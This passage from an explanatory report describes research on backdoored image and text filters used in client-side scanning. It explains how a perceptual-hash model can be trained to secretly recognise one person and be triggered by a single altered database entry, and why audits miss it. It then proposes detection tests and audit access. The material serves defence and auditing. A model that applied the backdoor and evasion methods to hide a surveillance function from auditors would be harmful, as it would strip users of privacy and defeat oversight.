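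The evidence on text filters is also indirect. Li and colleagues note that researchers studied backdoors in statistical spam filters before deep learning became popular. The compiler attack described earlier worked on two small language models that classify text, but not on a phone.

A backdoor that lets material through is hard to notice in ordinary use because its target output, "safe", is already the right answer for most pictures. Users also have little reason to report a miss. Apple's option to report a sender appears when the filter detects nudity, so a missed picture would not trigger it. The results stay on the phone, which protects users' privacy but also prevents the company from seeing a fall in detections, a possible warning sign.

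### A matching model with a hidden second purpose

In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) describe the most detailed experiment on the opposite fault. They trained a model that finds copies of known images and also recognises one chosen person.

Matching systems of this kind use perceptual hashing. Unlike a cryptographic hash, a perceptual hash changes only slightly when someone crops, resizes or compresses a picture. In this experiment, the hash is a list of 256 numbers, much like a face embedding. The phone calculates the hash of each picture a user shares and flags the picture if:

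distance between its hash and any hash in the database < T

The threshold T determines how similar two pictures must be to match. The database holds only hashes, because storing or sharing the illegal pictures themselves is a crime in many countries.

In the paper's scenario, the attacker supplies the model and the threshold, for example under a government mandate. The attacker can also add a few entries to the database and see the pictures that the system flags. The researchers started from the design that won a Facebook competition in copy detection and trained it on two tasks at once:

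total loss = (1 − w) × copy loss + w × face loss

The weight w balances the tasks. Both losses fall when pictures with the same label get similar hashes and pictures with different labels get different ones. For the copy loss, two edited versions of the same picture share a label. For the face loss, 100 photos of the target person share one label, while each photo of anyone else gets its own label, even if two show the same person. The model therefore learns to group photos of the target without becoming a general face recogniser, which an auditor would be more likely to notice.

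The researchers chose ten targets and trained a model for each, along with ten ordinary matching models for comparison. The table gives the median results.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Model with hidden purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of known images found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Share of those matches that were correct | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| New photos of the target recognised | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photos of other people recognised | 1.1% | 0.5% |
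| Photos of other people mistaken for the target, per million | 5.7 | 82.7 |
| All false flags in the complete system, per million general pictures | 2,873 | 2,774 |

The hidden purpose had practically no effect on the declared task, so measuring how well the model finds copies would not reveal it. Counting all the false flags would not reveal it either, because the total was only slightly lower with the hidden purpose, well within the normal variation between models.

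In the test, about half of the photos flagged as the target showed that person (a median precision of 48%). The share could be far lower in real use. Suppose users share a billion photos of other people and 100 of the target. At the measured rates, the system would flag 67 photos of the target and about 82,700 of other people. The attack could still work, because the attacker receives the flagged photos and could run ordinary face recognition on them. The people in the other 82,700 or so photos would also lose their privacy.

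A stricter threshold is a poor defence. At the strictest setting tested, the model found only 32.3% of copies but still recognised 65.5% of the target's photos. Other changes weakened the attack without stopping it. With 25 training photos of the target instead of 100, the model recognised 34.7% of new photos. A single model trained on all ten targets recognised 51.3%.

### How one database entry activates it

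The model flags the target only if the database contains a hash close to those of the target's photos. Adding those photos could alert anyone who checks the database, so Jain and colleagues altered an unrelated picture until its hash matched the average hash of the target's photos. They used photos of dogs to stand in for illegal images. The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals, with a median structural similarity of 0.98 out of 1. One such entry in the database worked as well as all 100 photos.

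Auditors have to test the model and the database together, because examining only the database would show what looks like an ordinary illegal picture, and testing the model with a clean database would produce no unexpected flags.

Jain and colleagues argue that the second purpose would be hidden even from an auditor who has both the model and the database hashes. They base this partly on a visual comparison of the model's internal values, which looked similar for pictures with and without faces. That is weaker evidence than a test with backdoor detectors. They acknowledge that an auditor with photos of the target could find the second purpose, but the auditor would have to know whom to look for.

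An attacker can also misuse a matching system by changing only the database. Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022), in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, tried to collect the photos that visitors take at a particular place, such as a room in a gallery. They added hashes of the scene, disguised as entries for illegal images, and achieved a surveillance rate of more than 40% after altering 5% of the database. Jain and colleagues cite a report that the main American database has more than five million hashes, so if the attack needed the same share there, it would take more than 250,000 altered entries. An attacker who controls the model needs only a single entry, which makes the attack much easier to hide.

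Hooda and colleagues also found that hashing systems that are better at recognising altered illegal images are more open to this kind of surveillance, so improving a system at its declared task can increase the risk. A doctoral thesis, *Perceptual hashing-based client-side scanning* (2023), repeats the hidden-purpose result, but it comes from the same university group, so it is not an independent check.

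### Testing without illegal material

Testers must not collect or store illegal images to test a filter, and for most of the work they don't need them. A matching model has no built-in list of illegal pictures, so a tester can build a substitute database from harmless photos, edit copies of them and measure how many of the copies the model finds. Both studies of matching systems used harmless pictures this way.

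The first test for a filter that classifies pictures needs only harmless photos and a way to read the model's scores. Suppose someone has added a DeepPayload branch with the target output "safe", and it activates by mistake on 1.7% of pictures, the rate estimated earlier for one classifier. On 10,000 harmless photos, it would activate about 170 times. All 170 answers would be correct, but their scores would be identical. A clean filter with an 8-bit output will also repeat some scores, because that output has at most 256 possible values. The tester should therefore look for a value that is much more common in the suspect model than in a trusted copy.

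The second test looks for the trigger:

1. Collect items that the filter catches. For a nudity filter, these can be lawful images of adults who have agreed to this use. For a text filter, they can be abusive messages written for the test.
2. Make several versions of each item. Add stickers, icons, borders, handwritten letters or faint patterns to pictures, and unusual words, emoji, misspellings or invisible characters to messages.
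3. Run every version through the suspect filter and a trusted copy, or another clean filter if no trusted copy exists.
4. Look for a mark that makes only the suspect filter pass many different items.

The clean filter shows which changes have an innocent cause, such as an added phrase that alters what a message means. As in the face tests, if the suspect filter still catches all 59 independent items with a particular mark, the mark works less than 5% of the time on that kind of material (at 95% confidence). A backdoor that responds to the mark only in illegal pictures would pass this test, so an organisation with legal authority to hold such pictures has to repeat the test on them.

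The tester should also add the marks to harmless items. If adding one phrase makes a text filter flag messages about the weather, the filter may be detecting something other than abuse.

### Looking for unrelated pictures that match

A hidden second purpose makes a filter match pictures that have nothing obvious in common. A tester can look for one by hashing a large, varied collection of permitted pictures, including many people, places, flags, logos and documents, with many photos of each. The tester then removes copies and near-identical shots and looks for groups of different pictures whose hashes are closer together than the filter's match threshold.

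For faces, the tester can average the hashes of some of a person's photos and compare the average with the hashes of ten other photos of that person. If matches are independent and occur at the same rates as in the experiment, 67.2% for the target and 0.5% for everyone else, at least four of the ten photos will match about 98% of the time for the target and about once in eight million tests for anyone else. Photos from the same event can match even if the model has no backdoor, so the tester should repeat any positive test with new photos. The test will also miss any target whose photos aren't in the collection, as is likely for a private person.

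An organisation that can use the real database has a better option because it doesn't need to guess the target. It can run a large set of permitted photos through the complete system and count the false matches for each entry. In the experiment, the database had a million entries and the system produced 2,774 false flags per million general pictures, an average of about 0.003 per entry. The target's photos produced about 83 false flags per million photos of other people, and replacing them with a single entry barely changed the model's performance. That entry would therefore stand out in a count by entry, although it would hardly affect the total.

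The test photos need to show people, because adding the target's photos to the database raised the median number of false flags on general pictures by only 0.3 per million. Some innocent entries, such as pictures with plain backgrounds, may also produce many false matches, so a reviewer could check a suspicious entry with a second, unrelated hashing method. If the entry matches photos of one person under the first method but not the second, someone may have altered the picture to produce that hash. This check and the count by entry are proposals based on how the attack works, and their detection rates are unknown.

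### Giving outsiders access

An outside auditor can run most of these tests with the model file, the threshold and the code that prepares the pictures. If the supplier won't release the model, it can let the auditor submit pictures and receive the full hashes or scores. A yes-or-no answer is not enough, because it hides the repeated scores and the groups of similar hashes.

For tests that use illegal material, the auditor can write the test and have an organisation that may lawfully hold the images run it in a closed system. The organisation returns only counts, such as how many items each mark got past the filter and how many false matches there were for each numbered entry, so the auditor never handles the images. The auditor should choose the marks and the harmless photos, and keep them secret from the supplier until the test starts.

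The audit must cover the versions that users receive. Signed releases can establish this for the model. For the database, the operator can publish a cryptographic hash of each version without revealing its contents. One new entry can activate a hidden purpose, so the authorised organisation should repeat the count by entry whenever the database changes, even if the model stays the same.
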